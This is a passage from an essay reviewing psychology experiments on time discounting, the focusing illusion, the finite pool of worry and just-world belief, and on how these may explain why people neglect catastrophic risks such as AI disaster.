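That difference matters a great deal for catastrophes, which are losses, because most research on discounting has been about gains. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, measured how the same people discounted both. In the first of their three studies, 65 people imagined winning $250 in a lottery or getting a $250 parking fine, and said what sum a year later would be equivalent. On average, they judged winning $250 now to be as good as winning $337.50 in a year (a k of 0.35), and losing $250 now to be as bad as losing $265 in a year (a k of only 0.06).

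These averages include people who did not discount losses at all. For the parking fine, 28 per cent either didn't care when they paid or would pay extra to get it over with. Nobody felt that way about the lottery prize. In the second study, which analysed answers from 118 people in areas with badly polluted air, 43 per cent considered a future illness as bad as a present one, or worse. The average participant considered twelve weeks of illness now about as bad as twelve weeks a year later.

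Hardisty and Weber suggest that people dislike waiting for an unpleasant event. Impatience may also work differently for losses. A person who wants everything to happen sooner will take both prizes and fines early, which increases discounting of gains and reduces discounting of losses. This fits another of their findings, that how steeply someone discounted monetary gains barely predicted how steeply they discounted monetary losses. In the second study, people who did well on a short test of trick questions were more patient about gains, but no more or less patient about losses. Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses More Than Americans*, also found steeper discounting of gains than of losses in a comparison of Chinese and American participants, so the pattern isn't limited to the United States.

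If k is 0.06, the government in the worked example keeps its plan, because on the payment date the loss of 100 counts as 62.5, well above the cost of 40. It would cancel only if k exceeded 0.15. The rate for lottery winnings is well above that threshold, but the rate for parking fines doesn't exceed it.

One year is a short delay, so the third study is more useful here. Half of its 146 participants considered delays of ten years. On average, people thought that 28 days of worse air starting now was as bad as 34 days starting in a year, or 58 days starting in ten years. At that ten-year rate, the loss of 100 would count as about 48 on the payment date, and the government would still narrowly choose to pay.

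Applying a discount rate from experiments on monetary gains to a catastrophe will probably exaggerate how much delay matters. Rates for losses don't carry over cleanly either. Participants could choose when to pay a fine but not whether to pay it, while the question about a catastrophe is whether to prevent it. Some people want to get a fine over with, a motive that doesn't apply to extinction. Dread of a disaster might make people willing to pay early for protection, or it might make them avoid the subject, and these studies don't show which.

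Money also differs from most other things in that people can invest it, which is a good reason to prefer $250 now to $250 later. When Hardisty and Weber asked participants to write down their thoughts, a fifth mentioned interest or investment returns for the financial choices, and none did for air quality. But average discount rates for money and air quality were similar, so investment can't have been the main reason for discounting either one. Hardisty and Weber think impatience and worry about an uncertain future are more likely reasons.

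### Lives now and lives later

Asking people about deaths is a more direct way to learn how they weigh future catastrophes. Cropper, Aydede and Portney did this in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), using telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A would save the 100 people whom pollution would otherwise kill this year, and programme B would save the 200 it would otherwise kill 25 years from now. A follow-up question changed the numbers to make the rejected programme more attractive.

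From the answers, Cropper and colleagues estimated how many future lives the median respondent considered equivalent to one life today.

| Delay in years | Future lives equal to one life today | Discount rate per year, compounded continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | about 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | about 45 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls with longer delays, as the hyperbolic formula predicts. A life loses five sixths of its weight over the first 25 years, then less than 3 per cent of its remaining weight a year over the next 75. Over five years, the discount rate for lives was close to the rate for money, about 20 per cent.

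The median doesn't show how strongly respondents disagreed. Given the choice between saving 100 people today and 7,000 people in a hundred years, 47 per cent chose the 100. At the other extreme, about 10 per cent preferred saving fewer people in the future to saving more people now. Some of them mentioned a responsibility to later generations, though others may have thought that the government was already doing too little for the future.

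Even at these steep rates, a disaster that could kill billions would carry enormous weight if it were fairly near. If an AI disaster were ten years away, which is well within the range that some experts now consider plausible, the median respondent would give each death about a third of the weight of a death today. Discounting at this rate could help explain why people do too little about the risk, but not why they do almost nothing, unless they believe that the disaster is much further away or very unlikely.

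The reasons people gave suggest that even these rates may be too high. Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives now why they did so. For delays of 25 and 50 years, 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, 31 per cent said that technological progress would provide a way to save the future victims, and 15 per cent said that the future is uncertain. Someone who expects technology to save the people in programme B chooses programme A because they believe those people will survive anyway, not because they give their lives less weight.

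The same confusion can arise with AI. Someone might prefer to spend money on today's problems because they expect researchers in 2040 to be better at making AI safe. That may be a bad prediction, particularly if AI becomes dangerous before 2040, but it isn't evidence that they care less about people who will be alive then.

Shane Frederick, who had led the 2002 review, examined this problem in a 2003 study. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives, and the apparent discount rate changed dramatically with the version. Responses to many versions showed no preference for the present generation. He attributed the differences to the way each question evokes some considerations, such as uncertainty, and suppresses others. For instance, people asked to choose between government programmes may wonder whether a programme will still be running in 25 years, a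 doubt that doesn't arise when they are asked whether a death in a century is any less bad than a death today.

Frederick's result makes it hard to treat Cropper's figure of 45 lives as a measure of how much Americans care about their descendants. The figure may still be a reasonable guide to how they vote, because real policies are also programmes that may fail.

Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested whether people discount future lives for selfish reasons. He asked 2,405 people in Britain to choose between pairs of policies that differed in cost, how many British lives they would save, and when. If people mainly wanted to benefit themselves and their own generation, their support should drop sharply for benefits that would come after their own likely death.

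Barnfield found no sharp drop in support when the benefits of a policy moved past respondents' own expected lifetimes. Among people aged 20 to 34, moving the benefits from 50 to 65 years away, roughly when they could expect to die, made them only 4 percentage points less likely to choose a policy. Moving the benefits from 65 to 100 years away made them another 12 points less likely, although they would probably be dead in either case. The pattern was similar for parents and people without children, and for people on the left and right. Barnfield concludes that uncertainty about whether policies will deliver is a likelier explanation than selfishness. But he reached that conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, since the experiment did not vary how certain the benefits were.

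He also found that the number of lives mattered more than the date. People much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives long after their own deaths to one that would save 500 within their lifetime. This is compatible with Cropper's result, though it sounds more generous to the future. The later policy saves 200 times as many people, and Cropper's median respondent required only about 45 times as many to accept a delay of a century.

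Surveys that ask people directly about future generations also find a good deal of concern. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues report in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations* that most people in four countries say they care about future generations, and that many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them. Yet many of the same respondents opposed policies to reduce global warming or the national debt. A person who cares about the future but expects the government to waste the money would give the same answers, so this opposition doesn't show that the respondents' concern was insincere.

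People may also misjudge how much others care about the future. An article in The Conversation (2026) describes two surveys of American adults, with 1,000 respondents in total. One group gave their own views about future generations, and the other guessed what the average American thought. The first group cared substantially about future generations, but the second underestimated how much Americans cared. This could affect politics, since Barnfield cites research in which politicians favoured short-term considerations when they believed voters wanted them to. A country could then neglect a distant danger even if most of its citizens were fairly patient.

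### Reasons to discount that are not errors

Frederick and colleagues distinguish *time discounting*, which includes any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from *time preference*, a preference for having something good sooner simply because it is sooner. Most experiments measure total time discounting, but knowing the reasons behind it helps in judging whether someone is underweighting a risk.

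Uncertainty is probably the most important reason, apart from impatience, for discounting later benefits. A promised benefit may never arrive, and the chance of something going wrong usually grows with time. If a flood barrier has a 3 per cent chance of failing permanently in each year, a sensible person will discount its benefits by about 3 per cent a year without being impatient.

Uncertainty can produce the falling discount rates that Cropper found. Suppose that a new safety programme is equally likely to be fragile, with a 20 per cent chance of cancellation each year, or robust, with a 1 per cent chance. Its chance of cancellation in the first year is 10.5 per cent. But a programme that has lasted twenty years is almost certainly robust, so its chance of cancellation in the following year is about 1.3 per cent. Someone who allows for this will discount steeply at first and gently later,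 much like a hyperbolic discounter.

However, this person won't go back on a plan as the date approaches. If the programme is still running after twenty years, she has good evidence that it is robust and will be more willing to pay for it, whereas the hyperbolic government cancels without having learned anything. Discount rates that fall with distance are therefore weak evidence of irrationality if researchers measure them on a single occasion, as Cropper and colleagues did. Ruggeri's test for present bias has the same limitation. A better test would ask people to make a plan, wait until the payment was nearly due, and see whether they changed their minds for no good reason.

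People can also count uncertainty twice when thinking about AI. An estimated 10 per cent chance of catastrophe already allows for the possibility that it won't happen. Someone who accepts that figure and then discounts the catastrophe further because the future is uncertain is making the same deduction again. It would, however, be legitimate to discount the benefits of a safety measure for the chance that the measure won't work.

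Growing wealth is another good reason to discount, at least for money. If people will be richer in fifty years, losing £100 will hurt them less than it would hurt people today. Economists often express this as

r = ρ + ηg

where ρ (rho) is pure time preference, g is the annual growth in what the average person consumes, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With no pure time preference, growth of 2 per cent and an η of 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent. This is the rate in the worked example, so a government could use it without caring any less about later generations.

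The argument from wealth applies poorly to catastrophes. Being rich doesn't make a person's life worth less to them. If a disaster would leave people poorer than they are now, g is negative, so this part of the formula gives later losses more weight. An official who applies a standard 3 per cent rate to a catastrophe assumes that the economy keeps growing through it.

People may also die before they can benefit. Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2006) give this as one of two theoretical reasons for people to pay less for a future reduction in their own risk of death than for an immediate one. The other is that they could spend or invest the money in the meantime. A 70-year-old who won't pay much to reduce a risk that begins in thirty years isn't making a mistake about her own interests. But she might still want to protect her grandchildren, and Barnfield's results suggest that people don't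 lose interest in policies at the point where they expect to die.

Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for uncertainty, wealth and mortality. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it is ever justified when the outcomes affect other people. Critics usually object that it is unfair to unborn people, but Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that it is also unfair to living people. If generations are 25 years apart and pure time preference is 3 per cent a year, a policymaker values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 about twice as highly as that of their children and four times as highly as that of their grandchildren, although all three generations may be alive now. The argument assumes that people care about their whole lives and not only the present moment, which seems reasonable.

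This is a good argument against using pure time preference in public policy, but it doesn't show that people who have it are psychologically biased. They needn't believe anything false, and an exponential discounter doesn't contradict herself. Frederick and colleagues observe that people generally don't regard their unusual choices about time as errors, whereas they often accept correction when they break rules about probability. Bias is clearest when someone drops a plan because the sacrifice it requires has become immediate, even though she still agrees with the reasons for it, since she has then failed by a standard she would probably accept herself.

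None of these studies of money and lives asked about AI, although other researchers have run an experiment that varied its forecast arrival date.

### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner argue that taking the danger seriously could make people prepare less, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future. Most explanations of neglect assume the opposite.

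Their model begins with a person who has no pure time preference. She prefers good things sooner only because she might not live to enjoy them later. In each year she has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Something a year away therefore gets a weight of

(1 − M) × (1 − m)

A 1 per cent risk of human extinction makes a purely selfish person exactly as impatient as an extra 1 per cent risk of a fatal heart attack, because either would kill her.

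Now suppose that she cares about her descendants as much as herself. Births replace deaths, so the weight becomes

(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

where b is the birth rate. If the population is steady, births exactly offset ordinary deaths, and the weight is simply 1 − M. Her own mortality no longer makes her impatient, because her children and grandchildren can enjoy whatever she leaves behind. But they can't protect her legacy from extinction, because they would die too.

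Someone who learns that the risk of extinction is higher than she thought becomes more impatient. A benefit thirty years away keeps 97 per cent of its weight if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but only 55 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it, and suggest that this helps explain why societies invest too little in preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters from AI.

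The effect on impatience follows from the assumptions and is fairly plausible for ordinary projects. Someone who expected extinction within a few years might sensibly stop saving for retirement. But the effect is modest unless the risk is very high. Suppose the loss of 100 in the worked example is a flood, and the risk of extinction is the only reason to discount it. The flood's weight on the payment date is then 100 times the chance that humanity survives the next ten years. The government cancels its flood defences only if that chance is below 40 per cent, which requires an extinction risk of nearly 9 per cent a year.

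The conclusion about preventing extinction itself is less secure. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, in that people may support a measure they believe will lower the risk. This exception is large, since few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail.

In their formula, the expected length of humanity's future is 1/M years for a steady population, where M is the annual risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected future is 50 years, and cutting the risk to 1 per cent adds another 50. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the expected future is 10 years, and cutting the risk to 9 per cent adds only about one. The paradox therefore holds for small improvements, because there isn't much point in slightly reducing one year's danger if something will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Large reductions are the exception. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent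 adds 90 years, which is more than the 50 gained by cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. People who think the danger is great therefore have more reason than others to support a measure that would remove most of it.

The model also assumes that the risk stays constant forever. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in the period when AI systems first become more capable than humans. If humanity survived that period and the risk then fell, the future could be very long, which would give people a strong incentive to get through the period safely. The extra impatience in Growiec and Prettner's model comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. When they assume that everyone knows the date, extinction no longer affects the discount rate before then.

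The model has a more basic problem as an explanation of present neglect. Growiec and Prettner themselves write that political decisions seem to treat extinction risk as if it were about zero. People who think the risk is zero can't be impatient because of it. The mechanism could discourage a society that had recently become frightened, or an individual who already was, but it can't explain why someone who has never worried about AI does nothing.

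The paper contains no data on whether frightened people behave this way. Its prediction would be fairly easy to test by giving randomly chosen participants a higher estimate of extinction risk and then offering them a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. If the model is right, those who believe the higher estimate should be less willing to wait. They should also be less interested in measures that would reduce the risk slightly, but no less interested in measures they expect to remove most of it.

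## Experiments on the focusing illusion

The experiments on vividness and delay began by asking people to consider a particular outcome, but outside the laboratory, most people spend very little time considering an AI catastrophe. The focusing illusion seems to explain why this matters. If people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and they mostly think about work, money and the news, then a risk they rarely think about should seem less important by comparison. The experiments on the focusing illusion support only the first of these premises.

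### Life in California

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) named the illusion and explained it as a mismatch of attention. Someone who has just become paralysed thinks about it constantly, but later spends most of the day thinking about other things, such as food and gossip. Someone imagining being paralysed thinks only about the paralysis, so they overestimate how unhappy it would make them.

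Schkade and Kahneman tested the idea on 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives on a scale from −5 to 5. Others estimated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied, with an adjusted difference of 0.01 points, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points and Californians 0.64, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

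The students were right that Californians like their weather more. Satisfaction with winter weather differed by 4 points between the regions. But the students wrongly expected this to make much difference to satisfaction with life as a whole. Students judging life in the other region rated climate as slightly more important than students judging life in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). When Schkade and Kahneman controlled for how much students expected people to like the climate, the expected difference in overall satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

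This doesn't prove that attention caused the error. A student who thinks California is wonderful will expect both better weather and happier people, and Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that such a general impression may have influenced some of the ratings. The students also didn't move, and those who chose a Midwestern university may mind cold winters less than the Californians would.

Simply mentioning a topic also had less effect than the name of the illusion might suggest. The researchers told half the students that the survey was about climate and well-being, but these students rated climate no more important than the other students did. The illusion seems to have come from comparing two places with obviously different weather.

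A better-known study suggested that a single question could produce the illusion. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Other researchers reported similar results for marriage and health. However, when laboratories in the Many Labs 2 project repeated the marriage version in 2018, asking more than 7,000 people about their romantic relationships, the effect did not appear, and the correlation was slightly lower when the relationship question came first.

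### Income and mood

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, compared people's beliefs about misfortune with reports from those who had experienced it. They asked working women in Texas what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and asked some of them to guess the percentage for people in various circumstances.

| Groups compared | Actual difference in time spent in a bad mood (percentage points) | Predicted difference |
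|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000 or over $100,000 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Women over 40, alone or married | −1.7 | 13.2 |
| Close supervision at work or none | 17.4 | 42.1 |
| No health insurance or excellent benefits | 4.5 | 30.5 |

Most of the error was in guesses about people who were worse off. Respondents guessed that women in the poorest households spent 58 per cent of their time in a bad mood, when the true figure was 32 per cent. For the richest households they guessed 26 per cent, when the true figure was 20 per cent. If people judge future disasters in the same way, the illusion should make those disasters look worse than they would be.

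The groups were fairly small, with 64 women in the poorest and 59 in the richest. Asking about rich and poor people together also hints that income should matter, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate its effect. But the errors are large and all go in the same direction, so the hint probably doesn't explain all of them.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers measure happiness. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income had a correlation of 0.32 with satisfaction with life as a whole, but only 0.06 with how happy they had felt from moment to moment the previous day. Kahneman and his co-authors suggest that asking about life as a whole may itself produce a focusing illusion, by reminding people of their place in society. Alternatively, people may reasonably value financial security even when it doesn't improve their mood, in which case momentary mood is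 too narrow a standard for calling their judgement an error.

### Football and other future events

If people exaggerate an event's impact because they forget what else will be going on, reminding them should make their predictions more moderate. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this in a series of studies reported in *Focalism*. The title is their term for thinking too much about one future event and too little about the others that will accompany it.

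In the first study, 88 football fans at two universities in Virginia predicted how happy they would be after a match between their universities' teams, a month or two away. About half of them first filled in a "diary" of a day soon after the match, estimating how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, friends and so on. These students expected to think about the result less than the others did, and expected it to affect their happiness less over the following three days. The diary made no clear difference to their predictions for the day of the match.

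A second study, with 263 fans, suggested that the more moderate predictions were also more realistic. By the Monday or Tuesday after a match, fans were no happier if their team had won than if it had lost. Some listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of the 283 thoughts were about the match.

The evidence that the diary made predictions more accurate is weaker, because the study that tested this directly had only 27 participants. Without the diary, students expected a win to raise their happiness by 1.43 points on a nine-point scale, but the next day it was 0.14 points below its usual level. Students who had filled in the diary expected a rise of 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54. Their error was less than half as large, but the standard test did not find a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.10). A test designed around the pattern the researchers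 had predicted did give a significant result.

Two further studies used imaginary events closer to the subject of catastrophe. In one, 73 students imagined a collision in space that killed several astronauts. A diary of only neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their predictions as much as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities. This suggests that the students expected ordinary life to distract them from the disaster, rather than good events to compensate for it. In the other, 62 students imagined an American victory over Iraq. Thinking about a typical weekday halved the happiness they expected to feel, from 2.16 points above normal to 1.08.

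Wilson and colleagues considered the objection that their prediction question and their later question measured different things. A fan asked to predict his happiness after a match may think the question is about how he will feel *when he thinks about the match*, whereas the later question is about his happiness in general. They replied that people had overestimated their reactions to an election even when researchers reminded them of it before asking how they felt. Linda Levine and colleagues revived the objection in 2012. In their experiments, people predicted their feelings about an election and an exam grade quite accurately when both questions were explicitly about the event. Part of the apparent error may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

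Wilson and colleagues also suspected that focalism is worse for the distant future. People thinking about an event next week remember that they also have a dentist's appointment, but they imagine an event next year as if nothing else will happen then. This would make a distant event seem *more* important, so it wouldn't explain why people neglect distant risks. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a bias that may work in the opposite direction, "future anhedonia", the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now. These two ideas don't establish whether people on balance overrate or underrate a disaster decades away.

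### From exaggeration to neglect

Schkade and Kahneman, who named the focusing illusion, were originally interested in global warming. They wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of later generations. They suspected that the illusion would make people exaggerate the future harm by underestimating how well their descendants would adapt. This suggestion calls for caution because the experiment did not test it and because the Electric Power Research Institute, which American electricity companies fund, supported the study.

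Their reasoning applies to some harms from AI but not others. People who lost their jobs to AI might eventually think mostly about other things and be less unhappy than they had expected, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to adapt. The experiments also measured how much people thought an event would affect happiness, not how likely they thought it was.

The argument explains neglect only if two further premises hold: people's attention is usually elsewhere, and a risk seems less important to them when they aren't thinking about it. The California study doesn't support the second premise. Students who judged life in the other region rated climate as more important, but they did not rate jobs, safety or friends as less important.

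Overrating one thing leads people to underrate others when there is a fixed total to share out. Schkade and Kahneman cite an experiment in which people divided probability among possible reasons for a car failing to start. Because the probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent, people gave too much to the causes on the list and too little to "other causes". Budgets and parliamentary time are also limited, so a minister who overrates this week's hospital crisis has less money and time for everything else, including AI, even if she would call AI extremely important when asked about it.

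The illusion can also make people overrate the danger from AI. Someone who spends all day working on AI catastrophe would tend to exaggerate the danger, just as an engineer working on a new product would tend to exaggerate its benefits. Bengio could have been subject to the illusion before and after he changed his mind, since he was absorbed first in research and later in the risks. Schkade and Kahneman note that the problem is less severe when people focus on something that really is important, but people disagree about whether AI risk is important.

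### The finite pool of worry

Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. This *finite pool of worry*, if it exists, would provide the fixed total that the argument about neglect requires. Concern about climate change fell during the recession after 2008, which gave the idea early support. But many other things changed in those years, and studies that followed the same people over time typically found that economic downturns had no such effect.

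The Covid pandemic was a better test, because it was sudden, frightening and had nothing to do with climate policy. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Ratings of the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, which asked about the threat to "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or about 0.09 SD. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid.

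Over the same period, people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. The fall was steeper on Facebook. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed all the links that Americans shared on the site and found that sharing of climate content dropped by 80 per cent in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during the wildfires that autumn.

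Attention may be limited even if worry isn't. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using surveys, tweets and news coverage in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses and reported that people whose worry about Covid increased tended to be more worried about climate change. The researchers concluded that worry spreads from one threat to another. That may be true, but the result might also arise because people having a bad month report more worry about everything.

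Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, did find a decline, using the British Election Study, a large survey that questions the same voters repeatedly. Between November 2019 and June 2020, respondents moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy on an 11-point scale of whether to prioritise economic growth or the environment. The share who named climate or the environment as the country's most important issue also fell, by about one percentage point.

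The surveys used different questions, which may explain why this seems to contradict the results of Evensen and colleagues. A person can think climate change is as serious as ever and still want the government to deal first with a collapsing economy. Beiser-McGrath found a particularly large shift towards the economy among people who became worried about their living costs only during the pandemic. That may be a reasonable response to a new emergency rather than a sign that they had run out of worry.

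The studies' different start dates may also matter. Evensen and colleagues first questioned people in April 2019, before a year of climate protests, Australian wildfires and a new British law on carbon emissions. Beiser-McGrath's comparison begins that November, after much of this had happened. If concern rose during 2019 and fell back in 2020, Evensen's comparison would show little change and Beiser-McGrath's would show a decline.

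Studies of tweets have also found less worry. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh's analysis of nearly 19 million tweets. When Covid cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, allowing for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. Fear again declined during Covid surges, most strongly in 2020 and less in each of the next two years.

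Tweets are useful because users wrote them without being asked about climate change. However, if the most frightened users switched to tweeting about Covid, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried about the climate. The surveys that followed the same individuals avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about worry, although tweets are better evidence about attention. The studies mostly agree about attention.

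The focusing illusion helps to explain a weakness in the surveys. Asking people how serious climate change is makes them think about it, so their answers can't show whether they had thought about it in the previous month. Asking them to name the most important issue doesn't direct their attention to climate change, and this was one of the measures on which concern fell, though only slightly. Similarly, people who say they are very worried when a survey asks about AI may seldom think about it otherwise, so AI's rank among the concerns people name themselves is a better guide to how much attention it usually gets.

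## Experiments on belief in a just world

A person can think about a danger often and still deny it, because accepting it would unsettle something they want to believe. Belief in a just world might give people this kind of motive to reject evidence of a coming catastrophe, whereas vividness, delay and attention only change how much weight they give the evidence. Most of the experiments, though, concern reactions to innocent people who are already suffering, and the few on future disasters are about climate change.

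### Lerner's theory

The psychologist Melvin Lerner became interested in the subject after seeing kind, well-educated colleagues blame mentally ill patients for their own suffering. Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, explained such reactions by people's need to believe that what they do affects what happens to them. Without this belief, they would have no reason to keep making an effort, just as a student who thought exam results were random would have no reason to revise. An innocent person's suffering is threatening because it is hard to hold this belief about oneself while seeing that it fails for others.

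People can respond to the threat by helping the victim, which makes the outcome fairer. If they can't help, they may decide that the victim did something to deserve it, or think less of the victim as a person, which psychologists call *derogation*. They may also deny that the suffering is happening. *Who Believes in a Just World?* (Rubin and Peplau, 1975) gives the example of Germans under the Nazi regime, many of whom denied the mass murders or concluded that the victims must have deserved them. People may also expect compensation later. *Compensatory Rationalizations and the Resolution of Everyday Undeserved Outcomes* (Gaucher, Hafer and colleagues, 2010) found that people make undeserved events easier to accept by believing that good and bad luck balance out in the end.

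A future catastrophe has no victims yet, so there is nobody to blame or derogate. People could still help, by trying to prevent it, or they could deny that it will happen. These responses have opposite effects on preparation, and the theory doesn't predict which one people will choose.

### The shock experiment

Lerner and Simmons asked 72 female students to watch another student on a television monitor, supposedly to learn how to recognise signs of emotion. The other student tried to memorise pairs of nonsense syllables and appeared to receive painful electric shocks when she made mistakes. She was acting, and the observers were watching a ten-minute recording.

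The researchers then told different observers different things about what would happen to her, and asked them to rate her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. Each observer's score was her rating of the victim minus the rating she had given herself beforehand. In an earlier experiment with these scales, average scores had never fallen below −10, even when the person being rated had done the raters some harm.

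| What the observers believed | Number of observers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| They had voted to pay the victim instead of shocking her, and the vote had succeeded | 14 | −5.07 |
| The shocks were over | 14 | −12.85 |
| They had voted to pay her, but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
| The shocks would continue | 14 | −25.78 |
| The shocks were over, but she had accepted them so that the observers could earn course credit | 9 | −34.00 |

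Another ten observers knew they were watching a recording, and had met the victim and seen that she was well. Their ratings were similar to those of observers who thought the shocks had just ended.

Observers who expected the victim to receive more shocks rated her about 21 points (about 1.1 SD) lower than those who knew she would be paid. Trying to help made no difference by itself, since people who did not know the result of their vote thought as badly of the victim as people who could do nothing. This fits Lerner's theory that observers need to know that things will turn out fairly. Observers also harshly judged the woman who had suffered for their sake, which fits the theory because her suffering was the least deserved of all.

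The evidence is weaker than these large differences suggest. The simplest comparison, between observers who thought the shocks would continue and those who thought they were over, went in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. The students also watched in groups of four to ten, so 14 observers made up only two or three groups. People who watch something unpleasant together may influence one another, but the statistical tests treated them as independent.

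Afterwards 65 of the students wrote comments that were clearly for or against the experiment. The 25 who criticised it gave the victim an average score of −5.16, while the 40 who approved gave her −24.35. Lerner and Simmons concluded that observers had to choose between condemning the situation and condemning the victim. But generally sympathetic people would probably dislike the experiment and like the victim whether or not they believed in a just world.

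The vote is the part of the experiment most relevant to prevention. Of the 25 students who could vote on what happened next, 23 chose to pay the victim. Researchers had told them to choose whichever condition would best test their ideas about emotional cues, so the vote did not measure kindness alone. Still, nearly all of them chose to end the suffering when they had an easy and effective way to do so. If people react to AI risk in the same way, those who believe a safety measure would work should support it, and denial should be more common among people who see no solution.

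### Measuring the belief

Rubin and Peplau's questionnaire measures belief in a just world by how far people agree with statements such as "Basically, the world is a just place" and disagree with statements such as "Good deeds often go unnoticed and unrewarded". High scorers tend to be more religious and more authoritarian, and to admire political leaders and existing institutions. This makes it hard to know whether a reaction comes from just-world belief or from something that usually accompanies it.

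According to The Jury Expert (2008), a journal for trial consultants, critics of the questionnaire object mainly to its low internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to different items don't agree very well. Some items are also partly about facts. People score higher if they think that men who keep fit have little chance of a heart attack, or if they reject the claim that careful drivers get hurt as often as careless ones. Someone who knows that exercise protects the heart and that careful driving prevents accidents will therefore score as a stronger believer in a just world. Later questionnaires, including one that Isaac Lipkus published in 1991, are more consistent, and some separate the belief that the world is fair to oneself from the belief that it is fair to people in general.

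Strong believers in a just world do not always think badly of victims, either. Rubin and Peplau describe an experiment in which student nurses judged a woman injured in a road accident. Strong believers rated her less favourably than weak believers did when she had caused the accident by driving without her glasses, but more favourably when the other driver had caused it. In other studies, strong believers were harsher towards defendants in mock trials. Rubin and Peplau suggest that strong believers may be especially hostile to anyone who causes undeserved suffering. A believer like this might respond to a warning about AI by demanding punishment for the companies responsible.

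Lerner's theory also links just-world belief to patience. He argues that children learn to give up small immediate rewards for larger later ones because they trust that their efforts will be rewarded. Rubin and Peplau mention some evidence that children who are better at waiting care more about justice. If this is right, belief in a just world could make people more willing to make sacrifices now for protection later, and so partly offset discounting.

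### What later reviews found

Several teams repeated the shock experiment in the late 1960s and early 1970s, usually with the same result. Hafer and Bègue (2005), in *Experimental Research on Just-World Theory*, reviewed the experiments since 1980 and criticised the research as unsystematic. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, carried out the first meta-analysis of derogation, covering 55 tests, and described the findings since 1980 as inconsistent at best. Some experiments found derogation, several did not, and a few found that people thought *better* of a victim whose suffering should have threatened their belief in justice.

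Dawtry and colleagues suspected that the methods had changed too much. Early participants saw what they took to be a real person in pain in the next room, whereas later ones mostly read a short description of somebody's misfortune. Studies with more emotionally powerful material did report more derogation, but they were also older, so changes in social attitudes or research standards might explain the difference. To separate these explanations, the team ran two new experiments comparing more and less powerful materials, such as real footage of a robbery and a written description of it. The more powerful versions again produced more derogation.

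This supports the idea that strong emotion makes people think less of victims, but not necessarily that they do so to protect a belief in justice. PsyPost's *New study suggests 5 decades worth of psychology research on victim derogation was flawed* describes a study in which people watched upsetting videos. Their just-world beliefs did not predict how they judged the victims. The study was correlational and its researchers called it preliminary. But its result fits the idea that derogation mainly relieves distress, because people would then do it whether or not they think the world is fair.

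### Dire warnings about the climate

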